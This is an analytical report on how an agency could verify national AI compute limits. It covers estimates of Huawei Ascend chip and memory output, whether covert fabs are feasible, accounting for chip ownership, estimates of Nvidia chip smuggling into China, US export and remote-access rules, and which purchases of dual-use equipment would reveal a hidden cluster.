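Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that Huawei would make only about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 without smuggled memory, but could make more than 5 million if memory were not a constraint. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, reported the same month that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Each 910C contains two dies, so counting dies as chips overestimates the total by up to a factor of two.

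Different assumptions about memory explain most of the gap between 300,000 and Epoch AI's 1.5 million. The two studies give similar estimates of how many chips China's own high-bandwidth memory could supply in 2026 (250,000 to 300,000 in one and 240,000 in the other). But Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, and they considered ordinary memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around memory it could get, and that chip makes up half of Epoch AI's total. A monitor tracking only high-bandwidth memory would have missed the 950PR.

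Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the total's figure of 750,000 950PRs also comes from a reported Huawei plan. The estimate of smuggled memory is even weaker. Epoch AI took two distributors' revenue in excess of its usual level, assumed that all of the excess came from smuggling at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

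Estimates for wafers differ more. Patel and colleagues gave SMIC a capacity of 45,000 a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that Nikkei's sources put China's whole output in that class at fewer than 20,000 in February 2026. SMIC is running nearly full, so the difference between capacity and output hardly explains a gap this wide. Tom's Hardware reports a combined capacity of 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025 at 22 nanometres and below, which makes the lower figure easier to believe.

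If SMIC can make 60,000 wafers a month, the 10,700 Huawei needs are less than a fifth of that, and memory is clearly the bottleneck. If SMIC can make only 20,000, Huawei needs more than half and has to compete for them. Cambricon, one of its rivals, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and phone processors use the same family of processes, as Tom's Hardware notes. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) names SMIC's capacity as the more immediate constraint.

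Yield could decide the question either way. The 1.5 million chips would need only about 5,300 wafers a month with half as many defects, but 22,000 with 50% more defects, which exceeds Nikkei's figure for the whole country. Satellite images don't show defect rates, so analysts have to get them from insiders or make a plausible guess.

Output estimates also depend on timing assumptions, because production is growing quickly. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a wafer to the finished chip, whereas JP Morgan, according to Tom's Hardware, estimates about eight for Ascend. Epoch AI also treats the capacity figures for memory as end-of-year values. Epoch AI's two assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese memory by three quarters.

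Demand provides a rough check on estimates of output. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight supply of components. It also reported that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them at one data center in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, so either DeepSeek will get a very large share, deliveries will run well into 2027, or the estimate is too low.

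### Could a covert fab make AI chips today?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to hold for some years, but they give no measurements. The Guanlan site mostly supports them, since its buildings were visible from the start. However, establishing the site's purpose took much longer, and an agency could similarly misjudge the purpose of a fab that a state had declared as a factory for phone chips.

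Their claim is also about frontier chips, but a compute limit applies to slower ones too. The Ascend 950 has about half the peak speed of an H100, so a violator would need about twice as many. The table shows how many wafers the 90-day runs calculated earlier would require if the chips achieved the same utilization as H100s. Their utilization would probably be lower, because Huawei's software is less mature.

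| Training run | H100s | Ascend 950s | Wafers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | 650 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 6,500 | 320 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 65,000 | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 650,000 | 32,000 |

A line that made 3,200 wafers a year would be closer to a research facility than a factory. It would still need a cleanroom, a full set of machines, including DUV scanners, and a team that could run a 7-nanometre process. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a state could assemble all this unnoticed. The EUV prototype suggests that secrecy is possible for one machine in one building, which is a much smaller project.

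For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP or lower, a monitor should worry more about known fabs than undiscovered ones. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month can process 3,200 in about five days. No estimate in the previous section is accurate enough to detect five days of undeclared chip production.

Memory provides a second check. Each 950DT carries four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 65,000 of them need 260,000 stacks. On Epoch AI's figures, that is more than a quarter of what CXMT and XMC could supply to Huawei in 2026. A diversion of that size would leave a noticeable gap in the memory accounts even if the wafer accounts looked normal. The check does not work for chips that use ordinary memory, such as the 950PR, although their lower bandwidth limits their uses.

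The claim is therefore convincing for a new fab that makes AI chips in volume, but much less so for a small line or a mislabelled plant. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves expect covert fabs to become feasible as the compute limit falls, though they expect the search for hidden data centers to fail first. That seems right, since even a small fab is much bigger than a few containers of chips.

### One large fab or many small ones

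A state could also spread production over several places. This makes each building less conspicuous, but it costs output and leaves other traces.

| Form of dispersal | Cost in yield and volume | What becomes harder to see | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small production lines | More defects, idle machines | The size of the operation | More tools and staff per wafer |
| Older process nodes | Almost four times the silicon at 14 nanometres | Any need for the scarcest tools | More wafers, and more power at the data center |
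| Separate packaging shops | Extra transport, handling and testing | Where the finished chips come from | Memory deliveries, orders for bonding machines |

Splitting production among small lines reduces output mainly by lowering yield. Engineers reduce defects by studying large numbers of wafers, so ten lines with 2,000 wafers a month each would probably learn more slowly than one fab with 20,000. If their defect rate were twice as high, the yield of the Ascend 950's dies would drop from 35 to 12 percent, and each wafer would produce seven finished chips instead of 20. With all 20,000 monthly wafers used for this chip, output would fall from 4.8 million chips a year to 1.7 million.

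Every production line also needs at least one of each machine, even machines it uses for only an hour a day. Equipment orders therefore grow even as the buildings shrink, which is a good reason to track chipmaking equipment as well as chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest.

SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and a typical 14-nanometre process fits about 30 million. A chip made on the older process would need nearly four times the silicon for the same number of transistors. It would also use more electricity for the same work, so a state that used older processes to make its fabs less visible would lose part of that advantage by making its data centers more visible. Designers can split a large chip into smaller dies to improve yield, and TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether smaller dies, advanced packaging and a doubling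 of SMIC's wafer production could together make up for an older process. But each additional die is another part that can fail in packaging, and one failure ruins all the good parts in the package.

Separate packaging is the least burdensome option for a state. China's memory industry already works this way. Firms such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's memory, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack their own. A monitor who sees one of these plants from outside is unlikely to be able to tell AI chips from other products, and would do better to track the memory that goes in.

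Huawei's network shows how much an agency can still learn about dispersed production. The company works through shell companies and plants that others own on paper, yet Patel and colleagues could report that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. That made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from almost nothing two years earlier. Such estimates depend on foreign suppliers whose sales outsiders can examine, so they will miss more of the total as firms like Aishengna replace those suppliers.

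## Tracking finished AI chips through customs, finance and sales records

Estimates of factory output tell an agency how many AI chips exist, but not who has them. For that it needs sales figures, customs entries, payment records and sometimes indictments. Chip accounting combines these by subtraction:

**chips that could be hidden = chips made − chips with a known owner − other chips with a known location**

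Koopmanschap and Barten do a version of this calculation with data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips made worldwide to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but they don't calculate how much of the remainder is traceable.

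Their "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) described a million H100-equivalents as about 5 percent of its world total, which implies a total near 20 million. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so if the missing million were all B200s, they could be as few as 440,000 physical chips.

A million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month at 40 percent utilization. A single site holding all of them would need around a gigawatt of power, which would be very hard to hide. Split up, they could form about 3,000 clusters, each able to do 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

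### How analysts assign chips to owners

Most of the 15.7 million attributions are estimates, not records of individual sales. Nvidia does not publish a customer list, but it discloses the share of its data center revenue that comes from the largest cloud companies, usually around half. Epoch AI divides that share among Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with their reported capital spending. Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from 11 percent to about 13 percent after this comparison, because the lower figure would have meant that Meta spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips in 2025, during an AI building boom.

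Analysts then have to turn revenue into chips, and large customers pay less per chip. If these customers account for a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by this factor:

**(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

With a 50 percent share and a 5 to 10 percent discount, they get 3 to 6 percent more chips. For a company with 3 million chips, measured in H100-equivalents, the difference between 3 and 6 percent is 90,000 H100-equivalents.

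Some companies disclose enough to allow a much better count of their chips. CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out AI chips, told investors that it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI used the growth in both figures over that year to calculate that each new chip needed 1,472 watts of IT power. It then converted CoreWeave's later power figures into chip counts and checked the result against revenue. The estimated number of chips implied revenue of about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. But CoreWeave published these numbers because it sells shares in the United States, and an agency can't expect the same from a state-owned company in a rival country.

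Epoch AI has no full breakdown for the owners of roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power. These owners include projects that national governments support and dozens of smaller cloud firms.

Timing also causes errors. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be in use until months later. The ownership figures leave out the $21 billion of unsold or undelivered inventory that Nvidia held at the end of 2025.

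Epoch AI corrected one such error in April. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The error was as large as the full million that Koopmanschap and Barten describe as missing, and it is unclear whether their figures predate the correction.

### Why the missing million is not a ceiling

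Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but not where they are or how they are used. The sites Epoch AI has identified hold about 15 percent of the world total, which leaves about 17 million H100-equivalents without a published location. Most are probably in ordinary American data centers. But if a company helps a government hide a project, its chips could be in an undeclared facility even though analysts know who owns them. The million is therefore an upper bound only if all the known owners are honest.

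An agency monitoring China has a more basic problem, because the data do not identify individual Chinese owners. Epoch AI puts all the chips that Chinese companies bought legally in one category with all of Huawei's chips. Nvidia's legal sales since 2022 account for about 400,000 H100-equivalents in that category. Most of the remaining 700,000 or so presumably came from Huawei, whose chips do not cross a border to reach Chinese customers or appear in a foreign seller's accounts. The agency has only production estimates for these chips.

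The 1.12 million also excludes smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI has a separate estimate. Adding the two gives a very wide range for China's total at the end of 2025:

| H100-equivalents in China | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production | 1.12 million | 1.12 million | 1.12 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.29 million | 0.66 million | 1.6 million |
| Total | 1.41 million | 1.78 million | 2.72 million |

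Uncertainty about smuggling alone accounts for a spread of 1.3 million, and the first row has errors of its own.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives an estimate, based on customs records, that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including what China made itself. This is close to the middle total in the table, which is 9 percent of 20.2 million. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although the two figures cover different periods and customs records can't count Huawei's domestic sales either.

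All these figures are about a year old. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter. If the world's stock grew at the same rate as sales, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, growing by an average of 2.5 million a month. An analyst who misjudged delivery times by two weeks would then make an error larger than the original missing million.

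### Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Smuggling is a good test of chip accounting because smugglers deliberately keep chips out of the records, and investigators have later found some of those chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total smuggled in two ways.

One estimate, by Epoch AI, starts from twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chips left the legal supply chain. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then adjusts for chips that never reached China and for undetected cases. The main unknown is the detection rate, which Epoch AI assumes is about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

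A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed detection rate. It assumes that half of the alleged chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, really reached China. If investigators and journalists detect 80 percent of smuggling, the total smuggled is 176,000. At 25 percent it is 564,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.4 million. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so varying the detection rate alone could produce nearly the whole range.

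The other estimate multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate through 2025 is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates into its headline figure of 660,000. The combined range is narrower than either estimate's range, mostly because averaging cancels independent errors. But these errors are only partly independent. For example, some of the chips that journalists saw on sale in China may be the same ones that prosecutors say left a server maker.

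| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Epoch AI modelled its dealer estimate on the one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the same 2024 figure to 2025. For part of its evidence, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers described their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied that some 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably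 unreliable. A dealer can advertise chips he doesn't have, and several dealers can advertise the same ones.

### Customs records and payments

Every shipment between two countries should appear twice in trade statistics, as an export from one and an import into the other. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. At the prices Epoch AI uses for its largest smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents.

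Smuggling is a plausible explanation because selling these chips is legal inside China. An importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, while the exporter has good reason to hide them from Malaysia's. There are also innocent explanations, since countries treat goods in transit differently and trade categories for servers include many that contain no AI chips. The comparison also depends on statistics that China publishes voluntarily and could stop publishing if it wanted to hide a project.

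Records of individual shipments are more specific but cover far less. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (All Eyes on Wagner, 2025) identifies six shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to two Chinese companies, together worth $642,060, or about 26 H100s at $25,000 each. One trail led from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan and Vietnam. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

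Payment records could fill some of the gaps. An American supplier and its bank can see who pays for a server, though the payer may be an intermediary. Loan records may be more useful than sales records, because companies sometimes borrow against their chips and a lender has reason to know where its collateral is. Its files may therefore contain locations that customs records lack.

### How the largest cases came to light

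Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. In the first, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, in March 2026 and charged him and two others with diverting servers. The second is an investigation of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that denies smuggling and faces no charges. The table also includes a smaller prosecution from March 2026, which BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes.

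| Case | Alleged quantity | Value | Route | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro executives | About 80,000 chips (141,000 H100-equivalents) | $2.5 billion | Through Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Indictment, after an earlier government hold on shipments to the buyer |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 missing chips (111,000 H100-equivalents) | About $1.7 billion | From data centers in Malaysia, if the chips went to China | Journalists compared imports with Nvidia's own count |
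| Hong Kong and US buyers | 750 servers, or 6,000 chips at eight per server | $170 million | Orders with false statements about the destination | FBI investigation |

Both large cases involve chip accounting for a single company. According to the Super Micro indictment, the front company had no capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

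This kind of comparison requires an accurate count at the destination. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits.

Even an indictment leaves it uncertain how much hardware reached China. Epoch AI reads the Super Micro indictment as alleging that $510 million of servers went there in April and May 2025, while FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, gives $150 million for the same two months. A guilty plea is better evidence, but the confirmed numbers are much smaller. In its plea deal, Hao Global accounted for 1,776 H100s that authorities believe reached China.

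Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of how much smuggling was found through records, informants or journalism. Sorting Epoch AI's list by whether a case reached a court gives a rough substitute. Court cases account for about 57 percent of the H100-equivalents and press investigations for about 43 percent. Informants have no separate share, partly because charges often don't reveal what started an investigation and partly because journalists combine records with informants' accounts. For example, the Financial Times used contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge to find $1 billion of restricted chips on sale in China, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

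Because there are so few large cases, the alleged total depends heavily on which ones happen to be found. If journalists had not investigated Megaspeed, the total computing power on Epoch AI's list would be 39 percent lower, and the other entries would not have revealed the omission.

Nvidia also has trouble tracking its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long dismissed reports of smuggling, but he changed his position in two hearings in December 2026. Accounts of the closed House hearing on 1 December differ. The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reports that he admitted Nvidia chips had been smuggled. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, says Huang acknowledged the diversion of American AI chips but did not specifically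 mention Nvidia's.

In his public testimony to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, Huang did include Nvidia's chips. He said the diversion probably happened through "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He maintained that none were diverted by Megaspeed, which Nvidia's general counsel had put on a no-sell list in June 2025. If chips disappear that many sales after leaving Nvidia, an agency can't find them in Nvidia's sales records alone.

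### The American rules at the end of 2026

US export controls determine which of these records exist. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, no longer refuses all exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case review of some exports, including Nvidia's H200. The policy limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to users in the United States, and it requires the recipient to screen its customers so that unauthorized parties can't use the chips remotely.

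These licences make smuggling harder to recognize. Before January, an H200 in a Chinese data center was strong evidence of a violation, but now an agency also needs to know whether that particular chip was licensed.

BIS extended the controls to rented computing power with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

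TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to roughly 750 H100s. At the utilization assumed earlier, 750 H100s could do 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and almost 10²⁵ in a year. They would draw around 1 MW, a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect, so BIS will have to enforce the limit through contracts and customer records.

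The rule produces more of those records. Data centers that share workloads count as one, and suppliers must keep evidence of how a data center checks who owns its customers. If a data center refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

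The limit applies to each data center or linked group, so an agency that wants a Chinese company's total still has to add up its contracts with unconnected providers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that the rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. These systems can run on the same chips as AI training, so a monitor would have to establish what the customer uses the chips for.

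It is also uncertain whether the rule will survive a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over such services. The law firm sees the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's powers.

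### Location checks need cooperation

Sales records don't confirm where a chip is now, but a check on the chip itself could. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes a check that measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a busy network also causes delay.

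This works only when the chip is switched on and connected. Avellar notes that the method reveals little while chips are in shipping or storage, which is when many of them disappear. The alternatives are inspections, which are expensive, and video tours, which an operator could stage or fake with AI. All three methods require access to the chip or the building. An exporter can demand that access as a condition of sale, but a foreign agency has no such leverage over a Chinese company that buys from Huawei.

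Third countries can help when the monitored state will not. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. An agency could use both figures to repeat the Megaspeed comparison for every site in the country.

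Nvidia has started to use tracking software called Fleet Intelligence against smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips and make exporters report diversion to BIS. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. At the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said lawmakers were still trying to pass chip export bills this year (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Even if the bill passes, it will do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China without location verification.

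## Goods that also have ordinary uses

Few organizations buy an H100 for anything except AI or scientific computing. Most other goods that go into a chip factory or a data center also sell to phone makers, gamers, banks and hospitals, so an agency usually learns very little from a purchase. Wasil and colleagues write that a sudden surge in imports of AI chips or other critical components, far beyond the known needs of a region's declared facilities, would indicate a violation. That is reasonable for AI chips but too strong for cooling equipment, because the surge might come from a new hospital.

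An agency can express the difference as a ratio:

**discriminating power = chance of the purchase if there is a hidden cluster ÷ chance of the same purchase if there is none**

Suppose an agency puts the chance of a hidden cluster in some province at 1 percent, then learns of a large order for chillers there. A hidden cluster would almost certainly need them, but a fifth of provinces place such an order every year for other reasons. The order is therefore about five times as likely if a cluster exists, which raises the chance of one only to about 5 percent. If the order were 500 times as likely, the chance would rise to 83 percent.

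How much an order stands out also depends on its size. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws 10 to 15 MW and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just under ten months. That is large enough to matter under most proposed limits, but the goods needed to build it are a small order by the standards of the industries that supply them.

### Immersion lithography tools

Immersion scanners, the DUV machines that SMIC uses in place of EUV, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer lines. ASML sold 279 DUV machines of all types in 2025, according to *Financial performance* in its annual report for that year. The investor site Finviz puts immersion models at 42 percent of the company's system sales, or about €10.3 billion. At roughly €75 million each, that is nearly 140 machines. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about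 20 percent in 2026, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026).

A lithography machine's model number does not show whether the machine makes advanced or ordinary chips. SMIC's 7-nanometre lines widely use ASML's NXT:2000i class and a comparable Nikon scanner, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. But ASML once acknowledged that SMIC could also use the older 1970i and 1980i to make chips at 7, 5 or even 3 nanometres, though inefficiently, as Tom's Hardware's *China vexed at expansion of ASML chip tool export controls* reported in 2024.

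Making the chips for a secret cluster would take very little scanner time. Matching 10,000 H100s takes about 20,000 Ascend 950s, which come from about 1,000 wafers at the yields estimated earlier. If each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures and a scanner handles 200 wafers an hour, one scanner could expose them all in just over eight days. More than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A state with that many scanners would not need to order another for a cluster this size.

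The purchase date is no more useful, because Chinese memory makers stockpile these machines too. CXMT and YMTC have enough of them for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

Spare parts may be more informative than the scanners themselves, because parts wear out with use. IO+ reports that Chinese fabs' yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. An agency with ASML's service records could look for scanners that use more parts than a fab's declared output explains, but it could not tell which chips those scanners had printed.

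The MATCH Act, a US bill introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion scanners to China and end the servicing of those already there. The Dutch government has rejected it. The ban might slow China's AI chip production, but it would also end the service records, and critics cited by IO+ expect Chinese firms to copy the machines they have.

### Gaming cards and slower AI chips

Gaming cards are a plausible substitute for AI chips, and they have a large civilian market. Makers shipped about 47.4 million graphics cards from the third quarter of 2025 through the second quarter of 2026. Peddie (2025) counted 12.0 million in the third quarter of 2025, in *Global add-in board market*, and I-Connect007 reported 11.5 million in the fourth. Peddie counted 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, and that 10 percent increase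 implies about 11.4 million in the first.

The number of cards that would replace 10,000 AI chips comes from IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, an older study by a Washington think tank. It estimated that data center chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. The cluster would therefore need about 30,000 cards:

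**30,000 ÷ 47.4 million = 0.06 percent, or one card in 1,580**

Most of those 47 million cards are too weak for the purpose, so an order of 30,000 would be a larger share of the suitable ones. A better comparison is with what Chinese AI companies already buy. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* cited a Financial Times report that they had bought more than a million such cards in a year. The order would be about 3 percent of that.

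At three cards per H100, the million cards would equal about 330,000 H100s. That is half of Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China through 2025, and a count of only data center chips would miss them. This conversion overstates what the cards can do. According to the Financial Times, they suit simpler work such as prefilling, in which a trained model processes a user's prompt before answering. They would be much less useful for a large training run, where chips must constantly exchange data.

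*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that stockpiling becomes more obvious as one buyer takes a larger fraction of the cards. Prices offer some support for this. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, has a list price of $1,999 but cost at least $7,199 by October. However, Nvidia has reportedly stopped making the card, which would also raise its price.

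Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* describes workshops that remove the processor and memory from a gaming card and solder them onto a slimmer board that fits in a server. Bulk orders for these boards and their fans would be better evidence of server use than orders for the cards, because gamers have little use for the converted version. The article's figure of thousands of conversions a day is a guess rather than a count.

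Purchases of older and reduced-speed AI chips are a clearer sign of AI computing, since nobody buys these chips for games. Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 to comply with successive American export rules, and both are weaker than the H100, as IFP's *The H20 Problem* notes. An H20 has a peak of about 148 trillion FLOP per second, so it would take 67,000 of them to match 10,000 H100s. That order would equal 2.5 percent of Nvidia's legal sales to China since 2022, which total about 400,000 H100-equivalents. An order that large would be noticeable, but the buyer could be an ordinary cloud company.

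Buyers can also get old chips secondhand, without a new sale by Nvidia. About 32,000 A100s, the model before the H100, would match the cluster, and data centers sell their A100s when they upgrade. Wasil and colleagues list using older chips and making chips locally as the two ways to defeat customs analysis.

### Servers, switches and optical links

The 10,000-chip cluster needs 1,250 servers, at eight chips each. Manufacturers ship more than ten million servers a year worldwide, so the order is about 0.01 percent of the market. Customs statistics don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, but the supplier knows which kind it is selling. An AI server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary server.

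The network that connects the chips is more distinctive. Engineers often arrange switches in three layers, with one link from each chip to the first layer and the same number of links between each pair of adjacent layers. With 64-port switches, 10,000 chips need about 780 switches and 30,000 links. If all the links are optical, each needs a transceiver at both ends to turn electrical signals into light, for a total of 60,000. Suppliers sell tens of millions of transceivers a year to cloud and telecoms companies, so this order would be well below 1 percent of the market.

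The number of links per server is more distinctive than the total number. This cluster has 24 fast links per server, whereas an ordinary data center needs only a few. An agency that can match a buyer's network orders to its server orders could therefore recognize an AI cluster even if the invoices don't list AI chips.

### Transformers, generators and chillers

A data center needs about 2,800 tons of refrigeration, the unit in which chillers are sold, to remove 10 MW of heat. Ten 300-ton air-cooled chillers would provide this. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use the same machines, and that 3 percent of American commercial buildings have central chillers. The country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so about 180,000 have central chillers.

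The cluster would also need a large transformer, probably with a spare, and about six 2.5 MW diesel generators if the owner wanted full backup. Factories and hospital campuses routinely place orders like this, as do cryptocurrency miners, at least for transformers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, about a thousand times what this cluster needs.

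Purchases of power equipment still give useful early warning of very large sites, though they don't show what the electricity is for. Buyers often wait years for a big transformer, so an agency may learn of an order for 500 MW of transformer capacity before the builders clear any land.

### Which purchases discriminate best

The best evidence comes from goods that have almost no buyers outside AI. The table compares three of these with the more ordinary goods.

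| Goods | Needed to match 10,000 H100s | Share of market or supply | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | Eight days on one machine | No new order needed | Makers of phone, car and memory chips |
| Gaming cards | 30,000 | 0.06 percent of a year's graphics cards | Gamers, designers |
| Servers | 1,250 | About 0.01 percent of a year's servers | Almost every large organization |
| Chillers | 10 | Tiny | Hospitals, hotels, offices |
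| Packaging equipment | A share of one line's time | No new order needed if a line exists | Makers of other advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | 80,000 stacks for 20,000 Ascend 950DTs | 8 percent of Chinese supply to Huawei in 2026 | Scientific computing, some network equipment |
| Rack-scale AI servers | About 60 | Small | Almost none |

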